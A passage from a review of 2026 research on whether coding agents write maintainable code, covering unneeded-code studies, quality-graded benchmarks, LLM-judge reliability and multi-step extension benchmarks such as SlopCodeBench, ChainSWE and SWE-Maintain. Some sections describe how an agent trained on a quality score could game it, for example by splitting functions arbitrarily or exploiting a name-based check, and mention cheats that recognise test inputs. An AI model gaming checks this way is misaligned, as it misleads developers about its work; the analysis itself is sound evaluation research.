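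Their method splits a patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It undoes one block, leaves the rest in place and reruns the task's tests. If the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded. The method also replays the agent's work to find the step that wrote each block. As a baseline, the researchers graded the human developers' patches the same way.

On Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. The agents' tests were useful, catching 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the code, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. A quality measure based on the size of the whole patch would penalise agents for this work.

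In the average agent patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% in the average developer patch. But a developer may have good reasons for code that the tests don't exercise, so the researchers had a language model write further checks that compare behaviour with and without each block. They counted a block as needed if removing it undid something the developer's patch also did. By this measure, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers. However, using the developer's patch as the standard favours developers, so it remains unclear whether agents or developers write less unneeded code.

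Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Of 3,987 unneeded blocks on Verified, agents wrote 83% while writing the fix itself and only 154 (4%) while exploring the code or reproducing the bug. For 89% of the blocks that the researchers checked, removing the block changed what the program did on some input, for example whether it raised an error. A reviewer has to decide whether each such block is a sensible precaution or has an unwanted side effect.

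Models with the same test score could leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each resolved about 81% of the Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all the models, the share of needed code had almost no correlation with the resolve rate on Verified. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code.

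### Graders with wider criteria

Some newer benchmarks combine tests of behaviour with other requirements a maintainer might have. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, released in June 2026, has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Snorkel sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it gains if customers lose confidence in simpler benchmarks. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison also contributed, including Karthik Narasimhan, a co-creator of SWE-bench.

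The task descriptions resemble messages between colleagues and don't specify function names, so for new features a second agent writes tests to fit each solution, following a recipe that an expert wrote for the task. Before accepting a task, Snorkel runs this agent three times on the reference solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty patch, which must never pass.

The "basic" score counts solutions that pass both the fixed and the adapted tests. The "tasteful" score adds four quality requirements: a list of task-specific criteria, a limit on bloat, consistency with the practices of the codebase, and quality relative to an expert's solution. The language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate consistency and relative quality out of 5. A solution must average more than 2 on each, which is a fairly low threshold. The table gives some of the results from November 2026.

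| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic passes that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

Adding quality requirements changes the ranking here. Gemini 4 Argon scores almost 20 points more than GPT-5.6 Terra on the tests alone, but the two are level when the score includes quality. The trend is more encouraging than in METR's study. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, the basic score rose by a third, while the tasteful score more than doubled. If the graders are right, newer models have improved faster in quality than in passing tests.

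With only 100 tasks, each score has a margin of error of several points. The measure also seems to have changed. Snorkel AI reported a tasteful score of 16.0% for GPT-5.5 in July and 29.5% in November, with the same harness and effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 24.0% to 30.5%. No explanation for these increases appears on the leaderboard, so scores from different months are not comparable.

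ExpertCrowd-SWE relies much less on a model's opinion. It comes from Toptal, a marketplace for freelance engineers, which has an interest in showing that benchmarks need expert authors. Thirty-nine of its engineers contributed tasks, and the final 100 are by 17 of them. Vrdoljak and colleagues told the authors to ask of each change, "would you merge it?" Each author then divided the task into weighted criteria and could add two kinds of stricter rule:

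- A blocker is a criterion that a solution must meet to score well. If it fails, the score cannot exceed a cap such as 0.60.
- A gate is a precondition, for example that the agent has left the project's own tests untouched. If it fails, the score is 0.

A solution that satisfies criteria worth 0.85 scores 0.85 if it passes every gate and blocker, 0.60 if it fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, and 0 if it fails a gate.

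Before a task is accepted, its grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the original code and a version with only a comment added. Many tasks also include control patches with known verdicts. In 35 tasks the grader must accept a different but valid solution, in 30 it must reject a cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs, and in 42 it must give a lazy attempt a low score. These checks are a good safeguard against the faults that audits found in older benchmarks. But 65 tasks have no alternative solution to show that the grader accepts more than one design, and no one has independently audited the graders yet.

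Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is fourth with 40.0%, and the three lowest-ranked models score between 32% and 34%. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs earned full marks. About one run in ten lost credit because of a blocker or gate. These losses lowered Opus 5.5's overall score by 3.7 points but did not change the ranking. The effect on a single task can be much larger. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job queue, Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sixth overall, averaged 75.6%.

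ExpertCrowd-SWE mainly measures behaviour. Ninety tasks use only automatic checks, most of which test what the program does, and criteria judged by a language model carry less than 1% of the total weight. Relying on automatic checks makes the scores more reproducible, but a solution could earn full marks on many tasks and still be hard to extend.

### Agreement with human reviewers

A language model's rating of code quality is useful only if it predicts how competent people would rate the same code. Snorkel states that it calibrated its judges against human reviewers, but its leaderboard gives no rate of agreement. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* compared model-graded criteria with test results for patches by 15 systems on Verified. This comparison is a reasonable check if the aim is to replace tests, but it can't show whether the grades reflect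 quality that tests miss.

*DoGBench* (2026) provides some evidence from documentation. Maintainers reviewed proposed changes to their projects' user documentation without knowing who wrote each one, and approved 242 criteria for judging them. A language model separately generated its own criteria, which covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria. Only 59.8% of the model's criteria matched any on the maintainers' lists, though many of the rest were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. Each project had only one maintainer, and listing the right criteria is easier than applying them correctly. Code may also be harder to judge than documentation, because problems such as the Norwegian tax exception arise from how distant parts of a program fit together.

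A grader can recognise such problems only if it has the relevant code. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the quality judge scores a patch 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, design and fit with the project, where 0 means a fault serious enough to block a merge. The judge has no tools and works only from the material supplied, so it could easily miss that a patch rewrites a function the library already has, one of the faults METR's staff found in their 2025 review. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) addresses this by having an agent explore the project before it writes the criteria. Another model then marks each criterion, weighted from 1 to 3, as met or not.

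Graders may also favour code that resembles their own. Snorkel's two judges are models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For ten of the 12 models from those companies on its leaderboard, at least 55% of basic passes also count as tasteful. Only one of the 11 models from other companies reaches that level. This could be favouritism, or the Anthropic and OpenAI models could write better code. GPT-5.4's result is evidence against a crude form of favouritism, because it is one of the judges and only 41% of its own basic passes count as tasteful. Human reviewers who don't know which model wrote each patch could settle the question.

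METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so perfect agreement is not a realistic goal. A fair test would have two maintainers review the same patches, then check whether the model agrees with each of them about as often as they agree with each other.

### Training agents on a quality score

AI companies train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and they could reward a quality score the same way. An agent might then learn to write better code, or it might learn only to raise the score. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an agent on a quality score and then has maintainers judge whether its code has improved.

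An agent could satisfy these measures without making its code easier to maintain. Splitting a 40-line function into two arbitrary halves would raise its Maintainability Index by about nine points, even if the halves made sense only together. In the filter task from *Needle in the Repo*, part of the check searches for the name `std::stoi`, so it would miss a duplicate validator that converts numbers another way. The scripts are hidden during evaluation, but an agent trained on their results over thousands of attempts could learn such tricks without seeing the scripts.

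The study closest to an experiment is by Goel and colleagues, who took 2,495 patches and removed every block of code that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. The average share of needed code rose from 93.6% to 97.5%, but 11% of the patches no longer solved the task, because those tests didn't cover some of the necessary code. The researchers also asked each model to justify every part of its patch and remove what it couldn't justify. This broke only 1.8% of the patches but found only about a third of the unneeded code.

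Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from the examples that models learn from. The benchmark's full tests could catch most of the errors this introduces during training, since a developer can discard any shortened example that fails them. No such test exists for a grader's opinion that code is clear or well designed. A company that trains an agent on one grader's opinion would therefore need to evaluate the result with a measure the agent was not trained on, such as blind review by maintainers or how long the next change takes.

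## Agents extending code over many steps

Developers find out how maintainable code is when they have to change it. Several benchmarks from 2026 recreate this by giving the agent a chain of tasks instead of one. The agent starts each task from the code it left after the previous one. An agent that hard-coded the Norwegian tax rate in the first task would have to deal with that exception when it added refunds in a later one.

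In most of these benchmarks, agents succeed less often as the chain goes on. It is much harder to show that badly structured code is the reason.

### SlopCodeBench and the code-search program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a small program to meet a specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a further specification. The files carry over from one checkpoint to the next, but the conversation doesn't, so the agent has to read its own code to learn how the program works.

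One problem is to build a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. Find exact words and text patterns in Python files.
2. Do the same for JavaScript and C++.
3. Find code by its structure, so that `print($X)` matches a call to `print` whatever its argument is.
4. Select code by more detailed rules and correct it automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the first checkpoint has to rework it at the second and again at the fifth. If the agent instead keeps each language's details in a separate component, it only has to add new ones. The specification fixes the command's options and output format but not the structure of the code, so the agent decides how to organize it. In SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the task description often names the functions to create.

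Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%. No model completed any of the 36 problems.

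The large gap between the core and isolated rates comes from hidden tests of error handling and of cases the specification doesn't spell out. Some of these may resemble the overly wide tests that audits found in SWE-bench, although the researchers tried to remove ambiguous ones. The gap between the isolated and strict rates is more relevant to maintenance. At 26 checkpoints, GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements but failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. It may have broken something that used to work, or it may never have passed that test.

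### Erosion and verbosity

The researchers also measured how the code changed as it grew. Their first measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

mass of a function = C × √L

erosion = mass of all functions with C above 10 / mass of all functions

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity and L is its number of lines. Suppose a program has three functions with complexities of 20, 4 and 5 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 20 × 10 = 200, 4 × 5 = 20 and 5 × 4 = 20. Only the first function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83.

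If a developer splits the first function into four with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5, no function exceeds 10 and erosion falls to zero. As with the Maintainability Index, an arbitrary split would improve the score as much as a sensible one.

High erosion can still point to a real problem. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program whose main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, while the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the command's options, but by the last version the program read them with its own code, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Adding an eighth option would require two more branches.

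The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate code elsewhere in the program. If a 200-line program has 30 lines that match a pattern and 50 that are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers computed both measures for 473 human-run Python projects on GitHub and sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, against 0.34 for the human projects, and an average verbosity of 0.44, against 0.19. Among the human projects with enough data, erosion rose over time in 53% and verbosity in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

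Among the human projects, small hobby projects and major frameworks had similar averages, so size or fame alone probably doesn't explain the difference in level. But the agents' programs and the human projects do different jobs, and the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code, which makes verbosity a harsher test for agents. High verbosity can also be a deliberate choice. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

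Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human projects. This figure is less informative because the steps are so different. For agents, each step is a checkpoint that adds a feature to a program only a few steps old. For human projects, it is the interval between two sampled commits, which can be any distance apart in the history of a large project.

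### Asking for better code

To see whether asking the agent for cleaner code would help, the researchers tried two alternatives to their plain instructions. In one, they listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. In the other, they told the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end.

| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate |
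|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both sets of instructions lowered erosion and verbosity from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same pace. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem when it was given the list of habits to avoid. The alternative instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

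GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, but its strict solve rate fell too, from 29 checkpoints to 18. If eroded code were the main reason agents fail at later checkpoints, the solve rate should have risen. Some of the drop may be chance, and the instructions may also have done harm of their own, for example if an agent told to avoid unnecessary checks left out one that a hidden test needed.

An analysis in the paper's appendix supports this. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018), while its number of lines had a stronger one (−0.212). Erosion was also more weakly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167) than the number of lines was (0.502). Like the older static metrics, erosion adds little to a line count as a predictor of future trouble, at least over chains of up to eight steps.

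### SWE-CI: working towards a later version

SWE-CI uses existing projects instead of new programs. Chen and colleagues took pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects to make 100 tasks. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent starts from the older version and has to make it pass the newer version's tests. (*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a larger published release with 226 tasks.)

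Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work in a loop:

1. The benchmark's software runs the tests.
2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements that describe the behaviour needed.
3. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.
4. The loop repeats until every test passes or 20 rounds are over.

After each round, the researchers compute the normalised change, a(c). If the old version passes n₀ tests, the target version passes n\* and the current code passes n, then:

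a(c) = (n − n₀)/(n\* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

a(c) = (n − n₀)/n₀ if n < n₀

Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. Code that passes 120 scores 20/50 = 0.4, and code that passes 90 scores −10/100 = −0.1. A score of 1 means the agent's code passes as many tests as the target, and −1 means it passes none.

EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average, in which round i has the weight γⁱ:

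EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Every round counts equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more when γ is larger. Suppose agent A scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over three rounds, and agent B scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Both average 0.4. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so A's overall score is 4.4/14 = 0.31 and B's is 6.8/14 = 0.49. Chen and colleagues reason that an agent like A has taken shortcuts that lowered its later scores, while B's code has remained easy to change.

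The evaluation covered 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. Most models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

The researchers also compared the models' code with the human version on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the humans on Pylint's style score, which covers things like naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The models also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the humans wrote the extra lines to improve the code's structure. That may be true, but the human version also contains months of work that the tests may not cover, and the index is a weak measure of maintainability.

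A more basic limitation of EvoScore is that the target never changes. The architect writes new requirements each round, but they all come from the same set of tests. Agents make most of their progress in the first four rounds, and the later rounds consist of what they found too difficult earlier. An agent's progress may therefore stall because its code is poor or because only the difficult requirements remain. As γ increases, the score increasingly depends on the final round alone, so an agent with messy code can still get a high EvoScore if it eventually passes the tests.

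### Multi-step SWE: hours of work at every step

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark with much larger steps. It has 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in all, and agents get two to four hours per step. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations, so the agent has to revise arithmetic it wrote two steps earlier.

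An agent solves a chain only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of its attempts (95% interval: 11.6% to 25.7%), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.8%. Thirty-eight of the 69 chains were not solved by any of the nine models, even with four attempts at each.

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, the model would complete a chain of eight steps about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because successes cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

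This clustering could mean that early errors ruin later work, or that some chains are harder throughout than others. Both probably play a part. In one attempt at a chain based on PDAL, a library for 3D scanning data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that a calculation gave an undefined result where the documentation specifies 0, but left the error in place because the code inherited from the previous release did the same.

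However, a failed step can leave correct code behind. In eighteen of the chains, the task is to make a library faster, and a step passes only if its speedup beats that of the benchmark's own solution. In 88.2% of the failed steps in those chains, the agent's code gave correct results but was too slow, so later steps would not inherit any error from it.

Some later steps are also inherently harder. In one chain, agents write a program that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and update it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. Of 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step and 11 passed the eleventh, but only three to six passed each of the last three steps, which add new cryptographic operations and transaction types. Starting the last steps from correct code would show how much of the drop comes from those additions, but Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

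### How strict scoring exaggerates decline

A score that requires passing every step in a chain falls as the chain gets longer, even if the agent's code never gets worse. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing each step completes five steps 33% of the time and ten steps 11% of the time.

Some benchmarks also stop a run at the first failure. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *EvoCode-Bench*, which has 26 tasks and 227 rounds, and give no credit for the remaining rounds. They argue that letting an agent continue would mix up its ability to keep a working program intact with its ability to repair a broken one. That is a sensible reason, but a single missed requirement in the second of ten rounds then limits the attempt's score to 10%.

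Shen and colleagues also tested each round separately, starting from a correct solution to all earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of these rounds, the best result of 13 models, but scored 44.0% on whole tasks, which put it third. An agent with a constant 79% chance of passing each round would average about 37% on a nine-round task if it had one attempt and had to stop at the first failure. They gave credit for the best of four attempts, which raises the expected score by an amount that depends on how similar the attempts are. The 35-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much the agent's own code held it back.

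SlopCodeBench lets agents continue after a failure, but its strict rate has a similar effect. If an agent misreads one detail at the second checkpoint and never corrects it, every later checkpoint fails, however good the rest of the program is. The isolated and core rates largely avoid this problem, although faulty early code can lower them too. The core rate still fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, so strict scoring can't account for the whole decline.

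### Harder steps, inherited errors or poor structure

Comparing the same step from different starting points can rule out some explanations. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long. Each agent attempted every bug twice, once in code where the project's developers had fixed the earlier bugs and once in code that contained the agent's own fixes. For three of the seven models, the table gives the share of bugs each one fixed.

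| Model | Earlier fixes by | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| | Agent | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| | Agent | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developers | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| | Agent | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The later bugs were if anything easier when the developers' fixes were in place, so the decline in these chains must come from the code the agents left behind. But that code was often wrong, as well as structured differently from the developers' code.

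On average, models fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they started each time from the developers' code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own. If agents' working code were much harder to extend than developers' working code, the second figure should be far lower. Building on their own code seems to lower models' success mostly in chains where they have already made a mistake.

The types of error fit this reading. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, the agent's earlier fix had usually changed too little. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' fix for one bug changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the bug report named, and a later test failed because it relied on the changes to the other three. This was arguably bad luck, since the report had not mentioned those changes. An agent that starts from the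 developers' code already has such changes in place.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Ten agents each built 73 features in 2 to 10 stages without learning whether they had passed. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared agents at the same stage of the same feature. Those that had passed the previous stage met the new requirements 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. Part of this gap arises because better agents are more likely to pass both stages. But earlier defects also contributed to 72.9% of failures at later stages, and the agents had nearly always failed to notice them.

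Wang and colleagues also found that when every earlier stage had passed, the success rate at the next stage was between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend as the feature grew. This rate should have fallen if agents' working code were becoming steadily harder to extend. However, the runs that get that far come from better agents and easier features, which could hide a decline.

The evidence on regressions is mixed. In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature had broken something else. But *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that broken tests accumulated as agents worked through 98 larger changes to seven projects. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but regressions held their overall scores down. Scores were above 80% when agents did each change separately and at most 38% when they did them in sequence. The two studies used different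 models and definitions. *SWE-Milestone* counts broken tests in all runs, including those where the new feature doesn't work, and its newest models date from early 2026.

Bad structure may also need more time to do harm. Three bug fixes or eight checkpoints are few compared with the changes a program might go through if a company keeps it for years, and an agent that can run for hours can get through code that would exhaust a person. In that case, the first sign of trouble would be rising cost. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, though the programs were also getting larger. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to give agents or people the same next task in two working versions of a program that differ in structure.

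## Controlled comparisons of agent-written and human-written code

Code can cause trouble later because it is wrong or because it is hard to change. ChainSWE ran each task both from the developers' code and from the agent's own earlier code, but it could not separate the two causes because the agents' earlier fixes were often wrong. Two later experiments make the same kind of comparison and also check whether the agent's initial code worked. In another experiment, human developers did the later task.

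### CodeThread: the same functions written twice

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, present CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two:

1. Delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task, but keep their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent write the missing code from a description.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue.
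4. Give the agent that issue twice, once with the developers' functions in place and once with its own.

The third step ensures that the two versions produce the same test results. Otherwise the agent might start the second task from broken code, or from code that already solves that task. Patel and colleagues call the two runs HA (human, then agent) and AA (agent, then agent). The developers' own solution, HH, is the baseline.

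They applied the method to four benchmarks, with one run per model and starting point. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model built on its own functions instead of the developers'. It covers only tasks that passed the filter for all four models. The task counts and the bottom row were calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
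|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

GLM's score on Pro fell 13.1 points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, a net loss of 34 tasks. By the rule of thumb for paired results, that loss would be significant even if the two runs had differed on every task. The smaller benchmarks provide little evidence, since each difference on Multilingual is a single task, as is Claude's gain on FeatBench. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks from either starting point, so the abstract of the study's conference version, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, overstates the result by calling the effect consistent.

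With only one run per starting point, many of the individual differences must be due to chance, but chance should affect both starting points about equally. Across all the tasks that passed the filter for at least one model, a model succeeded from only one starting point in 454 cases. That starting point was the developers' code in 292 cases and the agent's code in 162. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an imbalance, which amounts to a loss of about 5 points when models start from the agent's code.

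The average drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features, 8.21 for refactoring and 6.82 for tasks that combined features with refactoring. This order is plausible because refactoring often involves more of the code. But only 70 of the tasks were pure refactoring, and results on them ranged from a drop of 15.7 points for GLM to a gain of 2.9 for GPT-5.

### What the agents' functions did differently

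To look for causes, the researchers fitted a regression to the 405 of the 454 cases with complete data. It estimated which factors made success with only the developers' code more likely than success with only the agent's code. Static metrics of the agent-written functions, such as cyclomatic complexity, had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

Differences in input validation and error handling were a better predictor. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function continues with an empty one. Such differences multiplied the odds that the developers' code was the successful one by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If it would otherwise succeed in 60% of these cases, that would rise to about 73%.

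A language model classified the differences, and a human auditor who could see the model's answers confirmed 48 of 50 classifications. The odds were also higher when the second patch was longer on the agent's code than on the developers' code, but a longer patch may result from difficulty rather than cause it.

Most of the gap remains unexplained. The researchers had a language model examine 262 failures on agent-written functions that differed from the developers' in more than style. It traced only 54 (20.6%) to that difference. It is also hard to tell whether those 54 failures reflect wrong code or code that is hard to change. A function that hides an error may be easy to edit, but it behaves differently from the developers' version in a way that the original tests missed.

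CodeThread could hardly have detected the effects of poor overall design. The agent had to keep the functions' names and inputs, and its instructions listed the errors to raise and the steps to implement. In the Verified tasks, it rewrote fewer than two functions on average.

The filter may also put agents at a disadvantage, because it discards cases where the agent's new functions already solved the later issue, even though that code was arguably better than the developers'. Patel and colleagues say that a large majority of tasks passed the filter, but their counts on Verified range from 186 to 233 of 441, depending on the model.

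The models may also have seen the developers' code and its fix in training. A memorised fix would fit the developers' functions better than the agent's functions, which would make agent code look less maintainable than it is. The paper doesn't list this among its limitations. If memorisation were the main cause, the gap should be larger on Verified, where OpenAI's probes found more memorisation than on Pro, but for three of the four models it was larger on Pro. Pro tasks also involve rewriting more functions, though, so memorisation could still explain part of the gap.

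### SWE-Maintain: broken code and working code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, give the agent more freedom. Their instructions have a median length of 24 words and leave the implementation open. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes the project's developers made, in their original order. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own.

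The researchers replayed the developers' changes to check that the code still passed the earlier tests, except where a later change deliberately altered the behaviour. They then tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks.

The agents' success rate on these tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on human-written code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. When success also required passing all the earlier tests, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a drop of 14.0 points. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code and any gap is due to chance, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

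In 68% of the pairs, however, the agent's code was failing an earlier test before the later task began. The table separates these pairs from the rest and shows the difference, in percentage points with 95% intervals, between starting from the agent's code and starting from the developers' code.

| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
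|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Nearly all of the loss comes from code that was already broken. Agents solved about 112 fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, and about 103 of those are in the second row. The bottom row leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and 18 that the researchers could not check.

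Pan and colleagues conclude that working agent code is as good a starting point as the developers' code, and that the data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. That limit applies to the stricter measure in the last column, but for the new task alone, the interval includes a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. The two measures differ because agents that started from the developers' code broke earlier behaviour more often than those that started from their own working code.

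An example from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches, shows how a fault can spread. The agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent reused the same logic elsewhere and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it followed their method and passed.

The 14.0-point drop is likely larger than a careful team would experience. The agent never saw the tests it had failed, but a real team would normally keep such tests in the project, where the next agent could run them and notice the problem. In 28% of the cases with broken code, the agent had produced no valid change at all, which a team would probably notice before going on.

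Code can pass its tests and still be hard to build on. In one task, the agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, work in Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

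This is a real maintainability problem, but the comparison also favours the developers, because they wrote the later code knowing that the replacement existed. They would probably have written that code differently if they had been working with the agent's version.

The 647 pairs with working code also involve easier tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents met the stricter standard on 54.3% of these pairs, compared with 23.7% of the others. The comparison therefore underrepresents difficult changes, where design may matter most. Half of the projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines, and an episode is no longer than a typical ChainSWE chain.

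### Why the two results differ

CodeThread found a loss of about 5 points on agent code that passed the existing tests, while SWE-Maintain's best estimate is a loss of about 1 point in solving new tasks from working code. Part of the difference could come from how much the later tasks depend on the agent's code. In CodeThread, the later task always involves functions that the agent rewrote, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes. However, in an exploratory analysis by Pan and colleagues, an agent that had already changed functions the next task needed was more likely to succeed where the run from the developers' code had failed.

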